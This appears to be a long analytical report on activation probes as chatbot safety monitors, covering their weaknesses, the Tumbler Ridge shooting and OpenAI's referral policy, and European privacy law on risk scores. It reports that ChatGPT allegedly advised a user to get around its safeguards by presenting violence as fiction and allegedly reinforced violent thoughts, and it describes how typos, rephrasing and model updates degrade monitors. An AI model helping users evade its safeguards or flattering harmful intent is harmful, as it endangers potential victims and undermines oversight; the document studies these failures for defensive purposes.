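To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly passed only 8% to 37% of these rewritten prompts as harmless. GPT-4o then paraphrased some of them, and accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. For Llama 3.1 8B on rewritten AdvBench prompts, it rose from 20.6% to 96.0%. Because the content was harmless both times, the difference must come from the phrasing. (Some of it may come from awkward English like "a bread", which paraphrasing would also fix.)

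Single words also caused false positives. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process".

The models could tell safe prompts from harmful ones, at least in easy cases. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were safe, the models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. The probes had therefore missed a distinction that the models could make. But this test did not include the rewritten prompts, so we don't know whether the same phrasing would have misled the models.

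I think Wang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. A probe trained on just two collections can succeed by using any difference that separates them. But McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes probes on more varied messages, and those probes still worked well on six new collections.

### More varied data helps, but not enough

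*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 collections containing 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads). Fomin held out each collection in turn, trained a probe on the others and tested it on the held-out one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 in an ordinary test that mixed prompts from every collection. Across four models, the ordinary test overstated AUC by 0.080 to 0.165.

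This drop is much smaller than the one in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but the same confounding is present. Most of the collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could usually classify a prompt correctly just by detecting which collection it came from. Another classifier identified a prompt's collection from the model's activations with up to 96.6% accuracy.

To find the features that act as shortcuts, Fomin broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder and compared each feature's weight in the probe with its weight when one collection was missing:

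retention = smallest value of (weight without a collection / weight with all collections)

Suppose a feature for email formatting has a weight of −2 because one large harmless collection consists of emails. If the weight shrinks to −0.1 without that collection, the retention is 0.05, and the feature is probably a shortcut that identifies emails rather than harmlessness. A feature with a retention near 1 is useful whichever collection is removed. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts. However, standard methods for making a classifier ignore differences between collections did not close the gap, so shortcuts may be only part of the explanation.

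### How typos move activations

A typo can also cause distribution shift. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced letters with their neighbors on the keyboard and measured how much the activations changed direction. At the misspelled word, the angle between the old and new activations averaged 43° to 56° across three models. For comparison, the activations at the ends of two different prompts averaged 34.6° apart.

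About ten tokens after the typo, the disturbance was below 15% of its original size. A typo therefore most affects probes that read a single position shortly afterward, as many do at the end of the user's message. When "France" became "Crance" in a question about the capital of France, the activation at the end of the question rotated by 44°, though Llama still answered "Paris". A language model judged that the models understood the user's intent the same way in 94.6% of pairs of clean and altered prompts.

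David and colleagues trained a linear probe on 168,440 prompts from 29 collections, then tested it on prompts with about three small changes each, such as a misspelled last word, a stray capital and a missing full stop. At a false-positive rate of 1%, sensitivity fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, and adjusting the threshold could not undo the loss. The drop was hardly noticeable in AUC, which fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

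The researchers describe the probe's target as user intent, but here too the labels describe texts, not what their writers wanted.

They tried three kinds of defense. The first was to have the probe read more than one token position. Probes that used the whole message lost at most half a percentage point to these typos, compared with 12 points for the original probe. But when typos appeared throughout the message, a design that averaged over all tokens lost 16.8 points, while designs that could pick out the most informative tokens lost about 4. The second defense, adding typos to the training data, raised sensitivity on the altered prompts from 85.4% to 93.8%.

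The third defense worked best. After the user's message, the system adds about 30 tokens of neutral text, reads the probe at the end of that text, and discards the added text before the model replies. The typos are then far enough from the reading position for their effect to fade. Sensitivity was 99.3% on clean prompts and 98.7% on altered ones.

These results come from familiar collections. On seven collections left out of its training, the probe caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, even without typos. The neutral text raised this to 47.2%, but typos then lowered it by 4.5 points, compared with 3.5 points without the neutral text. Unfamiliar data was therefore a much bigger problem than typos, and the neutral text, which had been the best defense against typos, no longer gave much protection against them.

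### A few words that dominate the score

Adding more harmless examples doesn't always stop a probe from reacting to alarming words. Anthropic's probe for weapons-related exchanges was trained on plenty of harmless science but still raised false alarms. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to training that concentrates on the highest-scoring part of an exchange, which lets the probe do well by finding a few telling words.

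In one example, a user writing a science-fiction novel asks whether disease names such as "Ebola-X" and "Neo-Ebola" sound too derivative. The older design flagged the message.

The proposed remedy is to require evidence from several places. The probe still averages its token scores over windows of 16 tokens, but in training the score for the whole exchange becomes

score = (sum of the K highest window scores) / K

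The researchers set K to 8. For a smaller example, suppose K is 3. The windows of a harmless chat about a novel score 4, −2, −2 and −2, and those of a harmful exchange score 2, 2, 1.5 and −2. Taking the highest score would rank the harmless chat as more dangerous, 4 to 2. Averaging the top three scores gives 0 for the harmless chat and 1.8 for the harmful exchange.

The real windows overlap, however. Each starts one token after the previous one, so every word normally falls in 16 windows, and one very alarming word could still fill all eight places. A second change to the training helps by penalizing uneven scores across a harmless exchange, which discourages isolated spikes. Applying the same penalty to harmful exchanges tended to make detection worse, perhaps because real evidence of harm can be scattered.

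He and colleagues compared the designs mainly by their average sensitivity at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, giving the lower rates more weight than ordinary AUC does. On biology tests with Llama 3.1 8B, average sensitivity rose from 65.4% for the older design to 78.8% with the new scoring rule, and to 82.2% with both the rule and the penalty. A separate language model fine-tuned for the task scored about the same, at 82.4%.

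To test how the new design handles alarming words, the researchers took 64 terms associated with biological weapons and had Claude write innocent prompts around them, such as crossword clues, translations and typo corrections. A second model kept only the 448 prompts that no reasonable person would find suspicious. Every probe did worse on these than on the main biology tests, but the new design's advantage over the old one grew from 0.8 to 1.5 points of AUC with Llama and from 0.7 to 2.7 with Qwen. The fine-tuned language model also did worse, so the weakness isn't specific to methods that read activations.

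The new probe correctly passed the novelist's question, but most of the probes still flagged people asking for tips on *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease. He and colleagues report that performance still drops in long professional conversations full of technical terms. The alarming words appear in many places there, so a rule that requires repeated evidence can't distinguish an expert from an attacker.

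### Asking the model to classify before reading it

Models can often judge a prompt when asked, so a probe might work better if the prompt is followed by a question asking the model to judge it. The dashboard study's reading probes used this idea, and Anthropic tried it in probes for biological weapons. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested which part of the added text helps.

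They appended short texts to the user's message and trained a separate probe for each text on the activation at its end. One text was an instruction to start the response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. Another had the same form but used the meaningless labels "A" and "B". Others were instructions to classify the input by an irrelevant property or to read carefully, or a statement that the ocean covers most of the planet. They used 13 collections, nine of them with malicious prompts, and never trained a probe on the collection used to test it. The table gives the average change in AUC, in points, compared with no added text.

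| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Classify by length | −1.6 | +3.1 | +1.2 |
| Classify by grammar | +2.0 | +2.3 | +0.9 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 | +0.6 |

David and Fomin conclude that asking the model to classify improves the ranking, and that the names of the classes hardly matter, since "A or B" and "malicious or benign" gave similar results. But asking Llama to classify by length made the ranking worse. Some of the benefit can also come from adding any text at all. With a Gemma probe that picks out the highest-scoring tokens, the ocean fact raised AUC from 90.8 to 95.3, and the malicious-or-benign instruction raised it to 95.4.

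The names of the classes matter more for a monitor that must keep false alarms rare. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the Llama probe caught an average of 31% of malicious prompts with no added instruction, 22% when the instruction named the classes "A or B", and 51% when it named them "malicious or benign". For Gemma, the figures were 18%, 35% and 42%. The Qwen probe improved by less than five percentage points with either instruction.

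On Gemma, the added text also made different kinds of attack look more alike. For each collection, the researchers computed the direction from harmless to malicious prompts. Without added text, the average cosine similarity between these directions was only 0.18, so a probe fitted to one kind of attack had little signal to use on another. Adding an instruction to classify raised the similarity to 0.90. This may be why the probe transfers better, though it does not explain why meaningless labels should have this effect. Even with the best instruction, the probe missed about half of the malicious prompts on Llama, the model where detection was highest.

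### When the model changes under the probe

A probe's score can change even when the user's wording doesn't, because the probe depends on the model it reads. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chat models, then altered the models and applied the same probes. Storing a model's weights with less numerical precision, a common way to save memory, reduced AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) did so in 43% of cases, and fine-tuning a model with reduced precision did so in 54%.

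New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there. Duan also repaired old probes without new labels, by running the same texts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. This recovered at least half of the lost AUC in all 111 cases that needed repair.

A probe can also become unusable while its AUC stays the same. If a model update raises every score by one point, dangerous prompts still rank above harmless ones, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this in 18 tests of published model updates, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. AUC never changed by more than 0.006, but in the worst case, when a chat version of Mistral 7B replaced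 the base model, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At that rate, a million harmless prompts would produce about 151,000 false alarms instead of about 10,000.

In another case, the scores fell between two versions of Mistral's chat model. The monitor raised fewer false alarms, but its sensitivity also dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests in the first part of the study, which mostly compared base models with their chat versions. In the second part, which mostly tested updates to chat models, it doubled in two of nine. The prompt format also differed between the two parts, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

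Shire and Kim could restore the intended false-positive rate by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and setting a new threshold. Duan mapped the new activations back to the old ones, which preserved the ranking but often left the false-positive rate wrong. A company should therefore check both the ranking and the false-positive rate after every update.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) goes further and recommends retraining safety classifiers with every update, because simulated drift of 1% to 2% made them fail. But simulated drift may be harsher than a real update, because AUC changed little in Shire and Kim's tests.

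### Who bears the errors

A monitor with a low overall false-positive rate can still have a high rate for one group. Suppose biologists write 5% of harmless conversations, and the monitor flags 10.5% of theirs but only 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 0.05 × 10.5% + 0.95 × 0.5% = 1%, but more than half of the false alarms are for biologists' conversations.

These percentages are invented, but several measurements show the same pattern. Google's probe flagged harmless questions about computer security almost ten times as often as ordinary short prompts. Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a small language model did, and He and colleagues found the same weakness in conversations full of technical terms. It's reasonable to infer that chemists, biologists and security researchers get more than their share of false alarms. But these studies tested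 texts, and none counted how often members of a profession are flagged.

There is less evidence about novelists and game players. He and colleagues show individual prompts in which fiction or a game triggers a false alarm, but give no rate for either group. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of safe prompts, which suggests that false alarms could be common, although researchers wrote those prompts specifically to mislead detectors.

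Probes might also raise false alarms for people writing in a second language, since their phrasing may differ from the training data. Khatri and colleagues warn that probes could lead to heavier moderation of certain linguistic styles, but they did not measure this. The typo experiment doesn't directly support this concern, because typos mostly made the probe miss malicious prompts, although they also raised the scores of some harmless ones. Typos also differ from the grammar of someone still learning English. In He and colleagues' tests, a probe trained only on English had an AUC of 99.7% on other languages. This is reassuring for people who write in their own language, but the tests did not cover people who write in imperfect English.

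Missed cases instead harm the potential victims, including the user when the user is suicidal. Someone in a crisis may type quickly and carelessly, which could cause a probe that reads one position to miss them. This is also an inference, since David and colleagues' malicious prompts were mostly attacks on AI systems and requests for harmful help, not messages from people in distress. All these misses happened without anyone adapting to the probe, and determined users can also evade probes on purpose.

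## A flagged user and no call to the police: Tumbler Ridge

The probes in the last section missed harmful messages or flagged harmless ones. An automated system at OpenAI correctly flagged a user eight months before that person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. OpenAI employees read the user's conversations, and the company banned the account but did not tell the police.

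### From the flag to the shooting

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated review system flagged the posts, and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Management decided not to alert the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account for violating its usage policy.

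Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it missed this one. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's minister for AI that the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. Afterward, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) with information about her use of ChatGPT. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter to the town saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not reported the banned account.

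### The threshold and the lawsuits

OpenAI's stated threshold for going to the police was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Soon after the shooting, 1News (2026) reported that the company said it had not identified credible or imminent planning in the June conversations. According to O'Leary, the human reviewers had to decide both whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether the case warranted a referral to the police. They could find a violation without referring the case.

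The policy also left OpenAI some discretion. Two months after the ban, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said the company "may" refer a case to the police if reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm, Edelson, cites a company statement that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers showed up unannounced.

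The attack came eight months after the flag, so a reviewer who concluded in June that no attack was imminent may have been right, even though the user was dangerous.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, and 30 people who were at the school filed further suits on September 2. British Columbia announced its own suit later that month. The plaintiffs' central claim is that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat against real people and recommended telling the RCMP (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The September complaints allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators.

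OpenAI disputes this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Kwon also denied that political or public relations concerns played a part, and said the investigators report to him, not to Lehane.

The plaintiffs also claim that ChatGPT was defective. One complaint alleges that OpenAI built the model GPT-4o to reinforce users' violent thoughts instead of challenging them (Brumfiel, 2026, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*). Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Brumfiel that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear and that strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to people who need them.

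On December 7, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the suits. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company argues that it does not have the special duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

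The public may soon be better able to judge these claims. On December 3, a federal judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, as The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. The parties must still settle what happens to the complete logs.

### New rules for referrals

In a letter written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary said that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account now. The company had made its criteria more flexible because a user planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing in a conversation. Mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds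 in its automated systems.

The experts had begun working on the criteria "several months" before the letter, so probably before the shooting. The letter doesn't mention applying the new criteria to accounts OpenAI had already banned. Such a review might have caught this case, although the police would have been told some time after the original conversations.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) restated the rule more firmly. The company now writes that if a user's chats point to a credible and imminent danger to other people, "we notify law enforcement". The new wording leaves out "may" and "serious physical", but the reviewers still have to decide what counts as imminent and credible.

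OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also introduced "safety summaries", short notes about signs of danger in earlier conversations. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited time when a later conversation raises a serious safety concern. In internal tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

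These summaries provide some of the memory that the deployed probes lack. But they are written notes, and OpenAI describes them as a way to make ChatGPT's replies more careful, not as evidence for a referral. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain errors, which could lead the model to wrongly treat a user as suspicious in later conversations. OpenAI doesn't say whether a summary could carry over to a banned user's new account.

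### Where reading activations could have helped

Nothing public shows that OpenAI read any model's activations in this case. Its April 2026 statement says it detects harmful activity with classifiers, reasoning models, hash-matching (which recognizes copies of known files), blocklists and "other monitoring systems". The last item could include probes, but the statement doesn't mention them. We can still ask whether an internal signal would have made a difference at each step.

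As far as is known, the automated system found the first account without using activations. A probe might have done this with less compute, but the outcome would have been the same.

According to OpenAI, Van Rootselaar received a string of cautious replies after updates in the fall of 2025, wrote that she disliked the updates and said she would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. These exchanges presumably took place on her second account, since OpenAI had banned the first in June. ChatGPT was therefore treating some of her requests as unsafe at a time when OpenAI says it did not know she was back.

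It isn't public whether the automated system flagged the second account. If it didn't, a probe for harmful requests might have, but so might a count of refusals, which requires no access to the model's activations. Such a count would also flag novelists and people who test chatbots for fun, so it could do no more than help select accounts for review.

A reading of inferred intent would have been most valuable for telling fantasy from a plan. The Wall Street Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026) reported that Van Rootselaar planned violence and role-played or imagined mass shootings in dozens of chats. A reviewer who sees only a violent scene may not be able to tell whether its author is rehearsing an attack or writing a story.

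Fictional framing is weak evidence of innocence in this case. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fictional. If the model took that framing at face value, its internal estimate of the danger she posed would have been too low. But it may instead have continued the story while its activations still indicated danger, and a probe could then have given reviewers a warning that was missing from ChatGPT's replies. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in jailbreaks that suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal high.

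OpenAI could still test this if it has kept the model and the conversations. Running the same model on the same text reproduces its activations, at least approximately, so OpenAI need not have saved them at the time. Researchers could compare the readings on these chats with readings on violent stories by other users. A difference would be useful to know about, but researchers could not estimate from one attacker how often such a reading leads to a false alarm.

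Even a perfect reading of her intent in June would not have shown what she would do in February, because she may not have decided yet.

Some models can identify authors by their writing style, so activations might help match a new account to a banned user. But a system that compared one banned user with 800 million accounts and wrongly matched one in a million would return 800 wrong accounts and, at best, one right one. Ordinary account information, such as a shared phone number or device, would probably be more useful. Matching by style would also require analyzing every user's writing to find a few people.

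**The decision to act.** About a dozen employees knew of the conversations and discussed them. The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about why the company didn't call the police after the user was flagged. The plaintiffs say that investigators considered the threat credible and recommended a call, but their superiors rejected the recommendation, while OpenAI says the evidence fell short of its threshold.

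O'Leary said that OpenAI would now refer the same account to the police. Since the conversations haven't changed, this is good evidence that the referral rule mattered more than the detector. A high probe score might have strengthened the case for calling the police, but only if the employees had known how many people with such a score go on to attack someone.

### One attacker in a million users

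That share depends mostly on how rare attackers are. The following numbers are illustrative, because nobody has published real ones. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users will commit serious violence, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags

dangerous users: 100 × 0.95 = 95

harmless users: 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

precision = 95 / (95 + 100,000) ≈ 0.1%

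So about 999 of every 1,000 people flagged are harmless, even with an implausibly good detector. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe detected fewer than half of high-stakes conversations at ten times this false-positive rate, and its task was easier because a reader could judge the stakes from the text. A detector that relies on conversations also can't identify an attacker who never writes anything suspicious.

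A company could add a second check, as Google and Anthropic do in their two-stage monitors. If the second check has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 86 of the 95 dangerous users and 1,000 of the 100,000 harmless ones stay flagged. Precision rises to about 8%.

Odds make it easier to see what each check contributes:

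odds after a check = odds before × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

The odds that a random user is dangerous start at about 1 to 1,000,000. The first detector multiplies them by 0.95/0.001 = 950 and the second by 0.90/0.01 = 90, which raises them to about 1 to 12. A third independent check would have to multiply the odds by about 12 to make a flagged user as likely to be dangerous as harmless.

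All of this assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that the second check wrongly flags 1% of the harmless users flagged by the first, the same rate as among harmless users in general. Two checks that use the same text are unlikely to meet this condition. If the first detector flags a horror writer because of a realistic scene in a school, a second classifier given the same scene is likely to flag the writer too. The harmless users who reach the second check are those whose words look dangerous, so its usual false-positive rate no longer applies.

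If the second check repeats half of the first detector's false alarms, it leaves 50,000 harmless users instead of 1,000:

| | Dangerous users flagged | Harmless users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 95 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| With an independent second check | 86 | 1,000 | 8% |
| With a check that repeats half the false alarms | 86 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

Replacing one of the text classifiers with a probe would not make the checks independent, because the model computes its activations from the same words. Anthropic found that its probe and its text classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them can help, but by less than a calculation that assumes independence suggests. Human reviewers are somewhat more independent because they can consider context and past behavior, but they too depend largely on what the user typed.

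More independent evidence would have to come from outside the conversation. The police may know about earlier threats or access to weapons, and a relative may have noticed a change in behavior. The police can make checks that the company cannot, which is an argument for referring cases to them even when precision is low.

The harm done by a false referral depends on how the police respond. If a company reported everyone still flagged after the independent second check, it would report 86 of the 100 attackers, miss the other 14, and report about 1,000 harmless people. Reporting that many harmless people might be acceptable if officers first compared the names with their records. It would be much harder to defend if they went straight to each person's home, especially if many of those people were teenagers or mentally ill.

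Requiring the danger to be imminent lowers the detector's precision. If the 100 attacks are spread evenly over a year, about two happen each week. With the same error rates, a detector for users who will attack within a week would flag those two and about 100,000 others, so its precision would be about 0.002%.

We can't compare these calculations with OpenAI's record. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency government requests for user data and 126,597 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, but not how many users the company referred to the police for threatening violence. It also doesn't list how many similar accounts OpenAI banned without a referral whose owners never hurt anyone. The employees who read Van Rootselaar's conversations in June 2025 did not know which of the people whose violent accounts they reviewed would carry out an attack, even though those conversations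 look like an obvious warning now.

### Conversations about suicide

The numbers are very different for suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Çelebi's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025), so the first figure corresponds to about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

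Among 100 million users, 0.15% is 150,000 people, or 1,500 times the number of attackers in the illustration. A detector with the same 95% sensitivity and 0.1% false-positive rate would flag 142,500 of them and about 99,850 other users, so 59% of its flags would be correct.

The higher base rate explains the whole improvement in this calculation, but the two groups are also defined differently. The 0.15% are people whose conversations contain certain signs, which a careful reader can check, whereas the 100 attackers are people who will later carry out an attack. Future suicide attempts would be harder to detect than those signs, and their base rate would be lower.

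The response can also be gentler, so a false alarm does less harm. ChatGPT can suggest a crisis line or encourage the user to talk to someone they trust, and OpenAI can route the conversation to a safer model. In August 2025, the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may notify the parent in rare cases of acute distress, after human review.

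OpenAI accepts some false positives to find more people at risk, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. This is reasonable when a false positive means that someone gets a helpline number they don't need. But a gentle response can still be the wrong one. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so ChatGPT might point to a hotline at first and give a harmful answer many messages later.

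## Reading users and the law: privacy, profiling and disclosure

When a company stores its users' chats, reading the model's activations can make the loss of privacy worse, even though the activations contain no information about the user that the text lacked. Nobody at the company will read most of a user's thousand chats about recipes, headaches and rent, but a probe can reduce them to a database row with the entries "pregnant: 0.91" and "in debt: 0.84", which takes a second to read. Staff can search for that row, a thief can steal it, and it may remain after the user deletes the chats. The entries can also cover traits the user never mentioned, and users can't correct entries they don't know about.

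Such a table would be cheap to build. The user vectors in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* have 128 numbers and carry a model's beliefs about 13 attributes, including income and emotional state. At two bytes per number, a vector takes up 256 bytes, so for 800 million users the total is

800 million × 256 bytes ≈ 205 gigabytes

A table of vectors extracted from a chat model's activations would fit on a laptop. The model has already computed the activations, so extracting the vectors would take little extra computation. No public evidence shows that a chatbot company keeps such a table.

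### How much ordinary text gives away

A language model can infer private traits from text alone, so the privacy risk exists even without access to activations. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) reports an influential early test of this ability. In its opening example, someone complains online about an intersection where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this unusual turn.

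The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and spent about 112 hours labeling eight attributes, such as age, income, location and relationship status. Nine language models then guessed the attributes from the comments. The best accuracy was about 85% with one guess and 95% with three. The models cost roughly a hundredth as much as human labelers and worked 240 times as fast. They could still guess attributes from clues such as regional slang after anonymization software had removed personal details.

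The 85% is easy to misread. The labels were the researchers' own judgments from reading the profiles, not facts the users had confirmed. With 520 profiles and eight attributes, there were 4,160 possible labels, and the researchers assigned only 1,184 of them, or 28%. They had also chosen forums where people were likely to reveal personal information. The result therefore shows that models can mostly match a careful human reader when there is something to find. (In some cases, the models managed without the forum names and web searches that the labelers had needed.)

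The bigger change is in scale. Profiling 800 million people at the labelers' pace of about 13 minutes each would keep 86,000 people busy full time for a year, and that expense used to protect most people's privacy.

Neplenbroek and colleagues later tested a much newer model on single conversations from people who had reported their own traits. It beat a simple baseline on only two of seven attributes. The difference from the Reddit experiment probably comes from the amount and kind of text. A chatbot company with years of someone's chats has data closer to the Reddit experiment's, and *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) warns that separate disclosures can together reveal things users don't expect.

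Messages that AI assistants write on people's behalf can also reveal those people's private traits. *InferPriv* (2026) tests this by giving a model only the outgoing message and asking for up to three guesses about the sender's traits. Guessing that the sender needs transportation doesn't count, because the model has to name the underlying trait.

Researchers usually measure such attacks by their correct guesses. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines the attacker's goal as maximizing

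average over users of (number of attributes guessed correctly)

A wrong guess adds nothing to this score, but it can harm the user more than a correct one if a company stores it and acts on it.

### A risk score under European privacy law

Suppose a chatbot company uses a model's activations to give each European account a score between 0 and 1 for "likely to commit serious violence", and updates it after every chat. The main law that applies is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, meaning information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions about a person, such as an examiner's comments on an exam. A score linked to an account should therefore count as personal data, even though the user never supplied it.

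The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or behavior. The violence score clearly fits this definition. A probe that blocks one dangerous answer and leaves no record is harder to classify, because it evaluates a request and may involve no judgment about the person.

Profiling is legal if the company has a valid basis for it. For the violence score, the basis would probably be the company's "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the user's rights. Under the GDPR's preamble, these interests include telling the authorities about possible crimes or threats to public security, but the wording refers to individual cases. This wording supports reporting one user better than it supports keeping a running score for everyone.

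Stricter rules apply to data that reveal someone's health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. A suicide-risk score would probably count as health data. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that these rules also cover sensitive facts that can be inferred from other data, such as a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the rules apply whether or not the information is correct. A company therefore could not easily avoid them by arguing that it had recorded only the model's estimate. It would need an exception, such as the user's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

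Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A slightly more cautious reply from a language model would rarely have such an effect. Losing an account that someone needs for work might, and a police visit almost certainly would.

The company could argue that its software only produces a number and an employee makes the decision. The Court of Justice considered a similar argument in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts, and a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving such a score. SCHUFA said the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

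The case concerned credit, and the score went to another company, so it doesn't settle what happens when a reviewer works for the company that produced the score. Still, the reasoning suggests that having an employee approve each flag would not be enough. In the last section's invented example, only 8% of the detector's flags were correct. If reviewers confirmed 95 of every 100 flags, at least 87 of those 95 users would be harmless. Such a high approval rate would be strong evidence that the reviewers were simply following the score.

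Article 22 allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes them or if the user explicitly consents. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing parts of the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the package would clarify when an automated decision is necessary for a contract. A company could rely on the contract exception even if an employee could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that this change would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards and that other parts of the package would weaken protection for inferred sensitive data.

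None of this is law yet. The EU's member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. They want to keep the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The definition matters little for the violence score, because a company that can link the score to an account can usually identify the user.

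### Predicting crime and reading emotions under the AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned companies from using an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment relies solely on profiling them or on their personality traits. The Act's preamble justifies the ban by the presumption of innocence, since people should be judged on what they actually do.

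The ban has two limits. The word "solely" exempts assessments that also rely on other evidence, and the Act expressly allows systems that help a person assess someone's involvement in a crime when objective, verifiable facts already link them to it. If a user has described buying a gun and named a victim, a system that shows those messages to a reviewer probably falls outside the ban. A score that rises because the user seems young, male, angry and isolated is much closer to what the Act prohibits. A general axis of suspicion, like the one in Llama that combined hostility, distrust and malicious intent, would be hard to defend as evidence about a crime.

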